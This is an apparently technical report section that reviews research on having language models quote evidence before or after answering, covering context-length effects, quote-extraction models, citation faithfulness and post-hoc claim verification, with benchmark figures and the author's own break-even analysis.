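A model can also find what it needs and then fail to use it. Parvez argues that a long context makes this more likely, and several of the chain-of-thought replies in the paper show this failure. When asked in which Formula One team Damon Hill replaced Nigel Mansell, the model reasoned that Hill replaced Mansell "in Williams team" but then answered "Nigel Mansell". When asked which ancestries fewer than 7% of a town's people reported, it copied the right percentages, including 6.0% English, 5.4% Polish and 4.4% French, but then listed Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander.

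In these cases the evidence prompt gave the right answer from much the same facts. The contrast is clearest for the claim that a punk band called The Times exists. Under both prompts the model wrote that the context describes The Times as a British indie band. It then judged the claim supported under chain-of-thought prompting and refuted, the correct answer, under Evidence to Generate. Since the model cited the same description both times, finding the passage can't explain the difference. But Parvez chose these examples for display, so we can't tell from them how common the error is.

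Parvez also asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro why the prompt works. Their answers were that asking for evidence encourages logical structure, reliance on facts and accountability, and discourages speculation. These explanations are plausible, but they are not measurements of what the prompt does.

Incomplete evidence can lead to errors when an answer has several parts. One question asks how many points the Ravens, an American football team, had at half-time. They had scored three points and then two touchdowns worth seven each, for a total of 17. The evidence included only the touchdowns and gave the total as 10. In another case, the model had to add up the shares of a city's three smallest racial groups. The chain-of-thought reply listed 2.62%, 0.69% and 0.14% and reached the correct total of 3.45%. The shorter evidence reply gave 3.55% and left out the separate figures, which a reader or a second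 model call would need to spot the mistake.

The same weakness affected Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions of which Parvez used 500. With only the evidence in the second call, ChatGPT scored 41.6, the same as with chain-of-thought prompting. Adding the original context back raised this to 42.8. The correct answer to many of the questions includes more than one name, but Parvez had told the model to keep its answers very short. When asked who was in the video for "Don't Worry Be Happy", the model listed all three performers in its evidence but answered only "Robin Williams". With the context restored, it gave two of the three.

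Parvez then included both the evidence and the context in the second call for questions that began with a word like "who" or "did", and only the evidence for the rest. The score rose to 43.2, which is eight more correct answers than chain-of-thought prompting gave. On these questions, then, the second call helped only when it included the context for at least some of them.

### Later work with exact evidence

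LogiQA is probably no longer much use for retesting Chain of Evidences, since *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview did extremely well on it in 2024. Some later researchers have kept the idea of reasoning from evidence but dropped the paraphrase. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to build training examples in which one model writes out its reasoning about a text, and another inserts the supporting sentences, unchanged, just before the conclusions that depend on them. A model trained on these examples should learn to quote as it reasons.

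*Chain of Evidence* (2026), a separate method with nearly the same name, works on images of pages and marks the region that supports each step. Its smaller version identified the right documents in the right order for 89.7% of questions about Wikipedia pages, and the right regions for 71.1%. GPT-5 scored about 68% and 32%. Although it is a much newer model than Parvez's, it often identified the right documents but not the regions that supported its answer.

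## Reciting the evidence and then removing the long document

Several of the wrong answers in Parvez's paper came from models that had already written down the right facts, and Parvez suspected that a long context makes this more likely. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by padding short problems until they were long. Models that could copy out the evidence exactly still did worse on the problems as the input grew. The paper's remedy is a strict form of answer-from-extracts in which the model must copy the evidence word for word.

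### Exact recitals and wrong answers

Du and colleagues split each problem into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between them. To make the evidence as easy to find as possible, they kept it in one piece at the start of the input. The four kinds of problem were adding up three variables from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The padding was at first essays by Paul Graham.

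In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any error meant a score of zero. In the runs that measured accuracy, they answered without reciting. The main tests used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

On MMLU, Llama recited 97% of the problems exactly, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Bad recitals were far too rare to explain a drop of 24 points. Mistral's accuracy at summing the variables fell even further, from 68% to 2%, although it recited 99% of the lists exactly with the full padding. Retrieval wasn't always "perfect", as the title has it. Mistral's exact recitals on MMLU fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, which is close to the most it can take in, so some of its lost accuracy there may come from misreading the evidence.

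The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then moved the blank space in front of the evidence, which put the evidence right beside the question. Finally, they masked the padding so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The unpadded scores below vary slightly because each experiment had its own baseline. Llama's accuracy (%) with 30,000 tokens of padding was as follows:

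| Task | No padding | Essays | Blank space | Blank space, evidence beside question | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96–97 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 77.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 85.5–87.8 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 66.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8–63.2 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 43.5 | 41.7 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 9.7 | 25.6 | 39.0 | 7.3 |

Blank space did less damage than essays on every task, so distraction matters, but blank space still did a lot of damage. In one example, the problem says that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then three steps later wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

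Putting the evidence beside the question recovered much of the loss on the sums and the programming tasks, but almost none on MMLU and GSM8K. Nearness to the question, one suggested reason why quoting might help, therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

The masked condition is the most surprising, because the model has nothing to read that it wouldn't have in the short version. The difference is the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues link the drop to a positional bias that models learn in training. Their claim that length alone does the harm goes slightly beyond their tests, because no condition combined masking with evidence close to the question. When the evidence was close, the model could still attend to the blank space.

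Some newer models have the same weakness, often in a milder form. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long stretches of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82.8% to 80.3%. The models also reasoned less, and gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as many reasoning tokens as it did without the added text. Rodionov and colleagues examined the reasoning of three other models and found that most of what was missing was the checking they normally did after reaching a first answer. A prompt demanding maximum effort did not restore gpt-oss-120b's accuracy.

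### Reciting and starting again

If a long input does harm even when the model can find everything in it, it makes sense to shorten the input before the model answers. Du and colleagues did this with two prompts in their tests on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks. The first prompt contains all the documents and tells the model to copy the most relevant ones in full. The second contains only the copies and the question. When asked what type of film both "500 Years Later" and "Manson" are, GPT-4o copied the entries on the two films in the first call and answered "Documentary film" in the second. Evidence to Generate also used two calls, but in its first call the model could paraphrase and already attempted an answer.

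Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o had less room to improve. Its biggest gain was on RULER's second set of questions (QA2) at 32,000 tokens, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4%. On the first set (QA1) at 128,000 tokens, its accuracy stayed at 88.2%.

Shortening the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral also improved from 70.6% to 76.2% on problems with no padding. The recital or the second call may help by itself, or the gain may be due to chance. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Mistral's score on unpadded GSM8K problems varies between 64.2% and 70.6% across their tables, a wider range than the gain.

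The GSM8K result also makes the method look better than it would on documents such as leases and annual reports, which don't contain worked reasoning. The "evidence" in that test included reasoning steps as well as the problem, so a good recital gave the second call much of the solution.

The remedy raised GPT-4o's accuracy but didn't stop it from falling as the input got longer. On QA2, accuracy with direct answers fell from 71.2% at 4,000 tokens to 63.2% at 128,000. With the remedy, it fell almost as much, from 73.2% to 65.4%. Since the second prompt contains only the copied documents, the most likely cause is that the first call chose the wrong documents more often when there were more to choose from.

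Du and colleagues did not test having the model recite the evidence and then answer with the long document still in view, so their figures can't separate the benefit of reciting from the benefit of removing the document. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ReContext*, keep the document because a shortened text may omit a sentence the answer needs. Their software uses the model's internal attention to pick out relevant sentences and copies them next to the question. Across three small models and eight sets of questions at 128,000 tokens, mean accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.30, so copying can evidently help without removal. With all three models, the method also had a better average rank than two methods that shorten the text, although those methods chose their evidence differently.

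Rodionov and colleagues come closest to testing removal alone. They took reasoning that models had written with the Shakespeare in the prompt, added an instruction to check everything again, and let the models continue with or without the Shakespeare. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 68.3% with it and 71.8% without, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.5% and 69.3%. Removing the text helped both models, but by far less than Mistral's 31 points.

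Some evidence also supports reciting before the model starts to reason. *RecaLLM* (2026) found that models retrieved values from a text much less accurately after working through a mathematics problem, largely because they miscopied the values.

### How complete the recital has to be

A rough break-even rule shows how much it matters if the first call misses something. The rule is this report's own calculation and is not in Du and colleagues' paper.

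Let L be the model's accuracy with the long input, and S its accuracy with a short input that contains all the evidence. Let r be evidence recall, counted here by question, so that it is the share of questions for which the first call extracts everything needed. Suppose that a question with anything missing always scores zero. The remedy then scores r × S, and it beats the long input only if

r > L / S.

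For Mistral on GSM8K, L/S is 35.5/70.6, or about 0.50, so Mistral could miss the evidence for nearly half of the questions and still do as well as it does reading the whole text. For GPT-4o on QA1, using the score at 4,000 tokens as S, the ratio is 88.2/90.4, or about 0.98. If GPT-4o missed the evidence for more than about one question in forty, it would do worse than it does reading the whole text.

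Assuming zero accuracy on the incomplete cases is too harsh, because a model can sometimes answer from memory or guess. If it gets a share m of those cases right, the threshold becomes (L − m)/(S − m). Even if GPT-4o got half of them right, it would need a recall of about 0.95. The rule also leaves out any benefit from the recital itself. GPT-4o scored 92.2% with the remedy at 4,000 tokens, and using that figure for S, with m at zero, gives a threshold of 0.96. The exact threshold is uncertain, but it is high under any of these assumptions.

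Multi-hop questions make it harder for the first call to find all the needed evidence. If the call finds each of two facts 95% of the time, independently, it finds both about 90% of the time.

The rule implies that the remedy becomes less useful as models get better at reading long texts, unless their extraction also becomes almost perfect. Gemini 3 Flash's scores with and without the Shakespeare give a ratio of 0.97. On the one-fact questions of Banerjee and colleagues, it did as well on texts of up to a million characters as on short ones, so the ratio is 1 and shortening the text cannot improve its score. Weak models have far more room for improvement, but they are also the most likely to extract badly. Du and colleagues left their open models out of the RULER results because failures to find the evidence pushed the models' scores below the baseline.

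### Training a small model to extract quotes

One way around poor extraction is to train a model only to extract quotes. Bezerra and Weigang (2025), in *LLMQuoter*, did this with Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run cheaply, so that another model could answer from its quotes. They took 15,000 HotpotQA questions, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the context, question and correct answer for each, and told it to pick out the quotes that support the answer. Llama then learned to produce these "gold" quotes from the context and question alone. The training took five minutes and ran for 60 steps of eight examples each, which would cover only 480 of the 14,400 examples available.

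On 600 test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the share of gold quotes that Llama found rose from 48.3% to 68.0%, and precision rose from 43.6% to 71.0%.

Bezerra and Weigang then compared answers from the full context with answers from quotes, and the answers from quotes scored much higher. But these were the gold quotes, which Gemini had picked after being given the answer. According to the abstract, LLMQuoter raises accuracy by over 20 points, but the paper reports no test in which a model answers from the trained quoter's own output. The break-even rule suggests how such a test might turn out. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

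| Answering model | Full context (%) | Gold quotes (%) | Recall needed | Expected score at 0.68 recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 24.4 | 62.2 | 0.39 | 42 |
| Llama 3B | 57.7 | 83.0 | 0.70 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8 | 88.5 | 0.86 | 60 |

By rough estimate, the smallest model would gain a lot, Llama 3B would about break even, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would lose about 16 points. The 68% is an average, so the share of questions with every needed quote is probably lower, but a model with incomplete quotes can still guess some answers, such as which of two films came out first. The quoter still looks much more useful for a very weak answering model than for a decent one.

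### Evidence lost between the calls

Extraction can lose evidence even from a few sentences. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) gave GPT-4o mini ten facts that a search had picked from a long numbered list. Later facts in the list overrule earlier ones. When the model answered directly, it was right 67.2% of the time. When it first listed every fact that matched the question and then chose the newest in a separate call, it was right 76.0% of the time. Accuracy was 78.0% when ordinary code selected the newest fact instead.

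The two-step method clearly did better overall. In 10.5% of cases, though, only the direct answer was right, and Reddy and Challaram note that strict extraction sometimes rejected facts that did match. Letting the model answer directly whenever its list was empty added just 0.2 points. The direct answers were also generated with a more random output setting, which may explain some of the two-step method's advantage. On a second benchmark, with questions about long chat histories, the two-step method got 26 of 45 right and the direct method got 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

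Much stronger models also lose information when they condense a long text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, collected 200 tasks that an AI agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped the agent partway, had one of twelve recent models condense its history to about a tenth of the length, and let the agent continue with a limited number of actions. It then finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best condenser, Claude Opus 5. The agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of actions when the summary left things out, and to stop too early when the summary presented a tentative finding as settled. Copying quotes for a known question should lose less, because these summaries covered work in progress and had no single question to guide what to keep.

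Test scores don't always reveal such losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that condensing the history barely changed the scores of models that accept a million tokens, but about one of the agent's three rules had disappeared after the first round. In real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone vanished six times as often as descriptions of what to build. That is worrying for anyone extracting evidence from contracts, where the answer often depends on an exception.

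### Keeping the facts and discarding the reasoning

One safeguard against distortion is to have software copy the evidence. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) gives a model a question and a list of paragraph titles, and the model opens up to six paragraphs, one at a time. It keeps notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs, while software saves an exact copy of every sentence in those paragraphs. A final call receives the question and the saved sentences but not the notes, so a mistaken conclusion can affect the answer only by leading the model to open the wrong paragraphs.

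One question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs identify his mother as Eleanor de Bohun and her sister as Mary de Bohun. In a demonstration run, the model reached a wrong answer while reading, but in the final call it correctly derived Mary from the same paragraphs. A rival method, Reflexion, starts again after a wrong answer with written advice from the previous attempt. It named Humphrey's mother as his aunt five times in a row.

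Diehl and Lim used 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop sets, including HotpotQA, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The main baseline, called Direct, reads and reasons in turn and then submits an answer. The averages were:

| Method | Answer F1 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 47.9 | 3.2 |
| Checking every step before acting (Agentic SSR) | 47.5 | 35.3 |
| Up to five attempts (Reflexion) | 58.6 | 12.4 |
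| Evidence-Inference Reconstruction | 66.9 | 4.9 |

Reflexion had an unfair advantage because it stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, and a real user wouldn't have that key. But part of the lead over Direct comes from formatting, since up to 20% of Direct's replies with Haiku 4.5 couldn't be read as answers. Excluding those replies reduces the gain on MuSiQue, the hardest set, from 11.2 points to 3.8.

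A simpler comparison better shows the value of selecting evidence. Diehl and Lim also gave the model all ten or twenty paragraphs for each question and asked for the answer in a single call. This scored about 65.6 on average, only slightly below the full method, and cost $10 for all 6,000 answers instead of $44. Selection gave a clear gain on one set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it added about six points with each model. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Mini scored three points higher when given all the paragraphs, and the other differences were too small to show which method was better. Ten or twenty paragraphs is not a long text by current standards, so length put the single call at little disadvantage.

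When the model searched 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs for evidence, the final call improved on the answer submitted during the search by 21.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 with Haiku 4.5, counting only runs that had both answers. During the search, the model worked from its notes and the latest text it had received, whereas the final call included every saved sentence. The gain may therefore come from restoring the original text as much as from discarding the reasoning in the notes.

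The final call doesn't help when the evidence is missing. Of the 6,000 answers in the main test, 2,758 did not match the key exactly, and for 1,248 of these the model had failed to open at least one paragraph it needed. Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraphs and reran the final call, which corrected 26.8% of the 1,248. Rerunning it on the same incomplete evidence corrected 1.4%. Missing text therefore caused a good share of these errors, but many answers still didn't match the key after the paragraphs were added, some only because of their wording.

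In practice, nobody adds the missing paragraphs, so the model has to detect when any are missing. Diehl and Lim tested this by having the model review what it had gathered for each question and letting it open as many as two more paragraphs. It opened more on 49% of the questions, but it had missed something it needed in only about half of those cases. The extra reading corrected 211 answers and made 83 correct answers wrong, and it required 37% more calls.

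## Evidence before the answer or after it

Evidence-extraction prompts usually ask for the evidence before the answer, on the theory that the quotes will shape the answer. If so, asking for the answer first should remove the benefit. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) tried both orders with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4 usually did better when it answered first.

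### Seven prompts on five datasets

Elbakian and Carton took 300 items from each of several datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each answer. In MultiRC, the model decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a short passage is true. In SciFact, it decides whether a research abstract supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. In WikiAttack, it decides whether a comment on Wikipedia is a personal attack. In Evidence Inference, it reads a scientific article comparing two treatments and decides whether an outcome significantly rose, fell or stayed the same. In HealthFC, it decides whether a medical review or trial supports a claim about health.

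Each model got seven versions of the prompt. One had no examples, and the few-shot version added two solved examples for each possible answer. The evidence-first and answer-first versions also asked for quotes, either before or after the answer. For the other three, the experimenters supplied the human-marked evidence along with the document, supplied it alone, or cut it out of the document. GPT-4's accuracy (%) with six of these prompts was:

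| Dataset | Few-shot | Evidence first | Answer first | Evidence supplied, with document | Evidence supplied alone | Evidence cut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 66.3 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 94.7 | 90.7 | 63.3 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 72.1 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 78.3 | 83.5 | 94.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 |

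Asking for evidence first raised GPT-4's accuracy over few-shot prompting on Evidence Inference and HealthFC but lowered it on the other three datasets. The first two have long documents, so Elbakian and Carton suggest that quoting helps more with longer texts.

The two gains are less certain than they look. GPT-4 returned no genuine quotes for 40% of the Evidence Inference items and 15% of the HealthFC ones, and the published counts show that the evidence-first scores leave those items out. The 88.8% is 159 right answers out of 179, whereas the few-shot score seems to cover nearly all of the 300 items. To match few-shot prompting on the full set, GPT-4 would have needed about 84 right answers on the 121 missing items. That is possible, but an article that the model can't quote from is probably also harder to judge. On HealthFC, it would have needed only 21 right answers on the 46 missing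 items. Gemini's gain on HealthFC is the least affected by missing items. It failed to quote only once, and its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.9%, or about nine more right answers.

GPT-4 did better with the answer first than with the evidence first on every dataset except Evidence Inference, and the difference was significant on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. Elbakian and Carton conclude in their results section that having to justify the answer in advance slightly lowers accuracy. Gemini showed no significant difference on any dataset. In the introduction, they write that the order does not matter, which fits the Gemini results but not the GPT-4 results.

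Answering first also beat few-shot prompting on all five datasets with GPT-4, by ten points on HealthFC. The quotes can't have caused this gain, because the model wrote them after its answer. The most likely cause is the worked examples, which in this version included the evidence humans had marked and so showed the model what to look for. Dropped items may have helped here too. Worked examples may also explain the gain in Anthropic's 2023 test.

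### Wrong answers from the right evidence

Supplying the evidence raised GPT-4's accuracy to 94.7% on both SciFact and HealthFC, so finding the right passage matters a great deal on those datasets. Supplying evidence made no useful difference on MultiRC. The SciFact and WikiAttack scores probably overstate the benefit of evidence a little, because annotators mark no passage in a comment that isn't an attack, so missing evidence reveals the answer.

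Elbakian and Carton then sorted the wrong answers from the evidence-first prompt by whether the model had quoted most of the human-marked evidence and whether it answered correctly when given that evidence. If the model had not quoted most of the evidence but answered correctly when given it, they attributed the error to missing evidence. If it had quoted most of the evidence and answered correctly when given it, they attributed the error to confounding text it had also quoted. If it had quoted most of the evidence but still answered incorrectly when given it, they counted a misreading. The remaining errors, where the model neither quoted most of the evidence nor answered correctly when given it, have no clear cause. The counts below are for GPT-4 and then Gemini.

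| Dataset | Missing evidence | Confounding text | Misreading | No clear cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 5 / 6 | 9 / 5 | 17 / 15 | 10 / 11 |
| SciFact | 5 / 9 | 30 / 24 | 8 / 5 | 7 / 10 |
| WikiAttack | 0 / 5 | 26 / 40 | 46 / 39 | 5 / 4 |
| Evidence Inference | 5 / 15 | 3 / 6 | 5 / 11 | 6 / 6 |
| HealthFC | 40 / 24 | 7 / 6 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 19 |

Missing evidence is the main problem on HealthFC. It is also Gemini's most common problem on Evidence Inference, where GPT-4 made too few errors to show a pattern. An example from SciFact illustrates this, although it comes from the answer-first prompt. The claim was that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. The abstract opens by saying that such cells can differ markedly, but GPT-4 quoted nothing and answered that the abstract didn't settle the matter. Given only that opening sentence, it correctly answered that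 the abstract contradicts the claim.

Confounding text is the main problem on SciFact, and misreading is the main problem on MultiRC. On WikiAttack, misreading is the main problem for GPT-4 and ties with confounding text for Gemini. However, I would not trust the label "misreading" on WikiAttack.

If a comment isn't an attack, it has no marked evidence to find, so a model that quotes a harmless sentence as an attack may still get perfect recall. GPT-4's wrong answers fit this pattern, with an average recall of 0.92 and an average precision of only 0.18, so many of them are probably false alarms.

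Misreading limits how much any extraction step can help, because a better search does nothing for a model that misreads the right passage. In the lease, a model could quote sentences 4 and 5 perfectly and still count the 30 days from the wrong date. Elbakian and Carton consider misreading the more hopeful kind of error, since a person who sees the right passage next to the wrong answer can correct it. That is a good reason to show readers the evidence, but not to expect more accurate answers. On MultiRC, GPT-4 scored no higher with the evidence supplied than with few-shot prompting, and six points lower with the evidence alone, without the document. An answer-from-extracts prompt could therefore lose accuracy on MultiRC even if its extracts matched the human ones exactly.

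Low recall, meaning that the model misses evidence people marked, is often harmless. In 38 of the 50 Evidence Inference items where GPT-4 missed the marked evidence, it answered correctly both with that evidence supplied and with it removed. Elbakian and Carton infer that other passages supported the same answer. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, but an article can easily report its main result twice, and people may have marked only one of those passages.

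### Asking for evidence about a picture

A newer experiment tested whether asking for evidence protects a model from a false hint. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models questions about pictures, such as the colour of a polygon. They then added a hint in favour of a wrong option, either in words or as marks on the picture. One prompt asked the models to reason before answering. The evidence-first prompt also asked them to give visual evidence and mention any hints.

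A targeted error meant choosing the option the hint favoured. Across twelve comparisons, the evidence-first prompt raised targeted errors in seven, left them unchanged in two and lowered them in three. On 65 recoloured photographs, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's targeted-error rate from 83% to 95%. On 40 pictures of polygons, the same model followed the hint 39 times with each prompt, but the evidence-first prompt reduced the number of errors that didn't mention the hint from six to zero.

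Unlike documents, pictures have no sentences to copy, so the model has to put its evidence into words. If it describes a purple polygon as red, software can't find the mistake by searching the source. Ordinary documents, such as leases, also don't contain planted hints. Because the prompt asked for evidence and any hints together, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two requests. It is weak evidence about quoting from text, but it does show that a model can supply "evidence" for whatever answer someone has suggested to it.

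A follow-up raises doubts about why reasoning written in advance helps. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL 50 photographs with misleading hints and supplied the start of its reply. The model got 30 right when given reasoning it had written before the hints were added, 38 when given only its earlier answer, and one when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The edited reasoning was mostly generic, so better reasoning might have helped more, but here the model mainly followed the answer it was given. The same could happen in answer-from-extracts whenever the extracts reveal the answer, as they did in one of Parvez's examples.

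### Whether the answer depends on the evidence

Evidence at the top of a reply may have no influence on the answer below it, because the model may in effect have already settled on the answer and then picked quotes to suit it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for early decisions by stopping models' reasoning after each sentence and making them answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. This was a small model reasoning freely, without quotes. Some of the tasks only involved choosing a tool, and on those the answer almost never changed. An answer may also stay the same because it was right from the start. Still, writing something first clearly doesn't guarantee that it affects what follows.

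Changing the evidence and asking again makes it easier to test whether a model's explanation is faithful. Suppose a model answers that the landlord has 30 days to return the deposit and cites sentence 4. If someone changes the 30 days in sentence 4 to 45 and the model still answers 30, its answer didn't depend on that sentence.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. If a model knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds a document that agrees, its citation is correct but not faithful. They call this post-rationalisation. A reader can't detect it from the reply, which looks the same either way.

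Their experiment used Command R+, a model Cohere built to answer from search results. They collected its answers to real search questions, took short phrases it had given citations for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. Then they asked the questions again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

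Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that drew a citation in a test designed to produce such citations, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use. A relevant document with the right words added may also look like real support, though the 12% for random documents is harder to explain that way.

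Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a test closer to the lease test. They found a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. Six open models with up to 14 billion parameters repeated the original value from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that gave a clear result. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of these answers, although no passage still contained the value. They cited passages about as often when they answered from the text.

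Most answers therefore depended on the passages. Even when Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without context, it followed the altered passage in 191 of 220 cases. Within the Qwen family, though, the rate of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The rate was also higher when the change was less believable. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and the largest Qwen model often reported the false value with a warning that the source seemed wrong.

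This kind of test is easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title like "2016 Summer Olympics". That mistake roughly doubled the measured rates. Removing a passage instead of changing it works poorly, because the model may still get the same value from the other passages or from memory.

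Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software that checks if a passage supports a claim could identify which answers the model had given from memory. It did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. In ordinary use that would defeat any such check, but it can't explain this result, because the altered passages no longer agreed with the answers from memory. A good checker should have noticed the conflict, so the failure looks more like a weakness in the checkers.

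Some evidence also comes from a model's internal activity. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions with a relevant or an irrelevant document, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. It depended less on the activity at the answer itself. They conclude that the model may add citations through a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. That would explain why Command R+ cited documents with a stray phrase in them, though the two models may well work differently.

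These experiments all used numbered citations. Copying a whole sentence before answering may tie the answer more closely to the text, but that needs a separate test with similarly altered passages.

### Looking for support afterwards

Evidence that a model finds after answering can't explain how it reached the answer, but it can still show whether the text supports it. For example, a model asked about a lease may make a claim it remembers from a different lease, and the lease it was given may still support that claim. The value of this check depends on what happens to the claims that have no support.

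Anthropic's guide advises retracting claims that lack a supporting quote. In its example, a press release for a security product, Claude must replace each removed claim with empty square brackets so an editor can see the gaps. The guide gives no figures for how well this works.

In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) evaluated a similar method, which asks the model to judge each claim but doesn't require a quote. Models summarised the abstracts of eight papers in answer to a question, citing a paper for each claim. A model then checked each sentence that had a citation against the abstracts it cited, wrote a criticism of every unsupported sentence, and used the criticisms to revise the summary. One summary said a study had found shorter waiting times for some patients, when the abstract said only that the study had investigated them.

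The estimated number of unsupported claims per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4, from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2, from 0.62 to 0.49 for ChatGPT and from 1.57 to 1.24 for Claude Instant. When George and Stuhlmüller simply asked GPT-4 to find and fix its own false claims, the number their checker detected rose from 1.55 to 2.13, so checking one sentence at a time evidently matters.

These estimates depend on the checker. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of its verdicts and agreed with all the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They therefore multiplied all the counts from before and after revision by two-thirds. But the revision was meant to satisfy the same kind of check that then counted the remaining errors, so the counts may overstate the improvement. George and Stuhlmüller also didn't measure how much useful content the revisions removed.

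Hiding the draft from the model that checks it can help. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model write questions to test its own draft and then answer them. The model had no supplied text, so the results don't measure groundedness. On one set of list questions, the share of correct names rose from 17% to 29% when the model could see its draft while checking, and to 36% when it couldn't. But the average number of correct names per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

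Later work confirms that checking afterwards removes good material along with the bad. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared ways of handling unsupported claims in 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting the claims, as Anthropic's guide recommends, reduced the share of answers with unsupported content the most, but kept only 64% of the text. Rewriting them kept 80%. In the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", for example, only the date lacked support. Deletion removed the prison term too, while the rewrite kept it.

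The size of the benefit is uncertain. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39, 26 or 4 percentage points, depending on which of three models judged the results. The checker also flagged far too many claims. Where Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare its verdicts with human markings, 60% of the claims it flagged had nothing wrong with them, and the process edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean.

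A stronger writing model doesn't remove this problem. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer questions about heart disease from memory and GPT-4.1 mini check each claim against the guidelines. They reviewed all 606 claims the checker rejected on its first pass and found that only 284 were real hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by the checker, and most of the rest came from other sources or other versions of the guidelines. They estimate that the process still cut errors about tenfold, but the corrections introduced 35% of the errors that remained.

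Whether to cite while writing or afterwards also depends on what the reader needs. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches using several methods, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. On the fact-checking set FEVER, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but cited only 27% of the sources it should have. For citing afterwards, the figures were 75% and 74%. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. The methods also differed in ways other than timing, so timing alone may not explain the gap.

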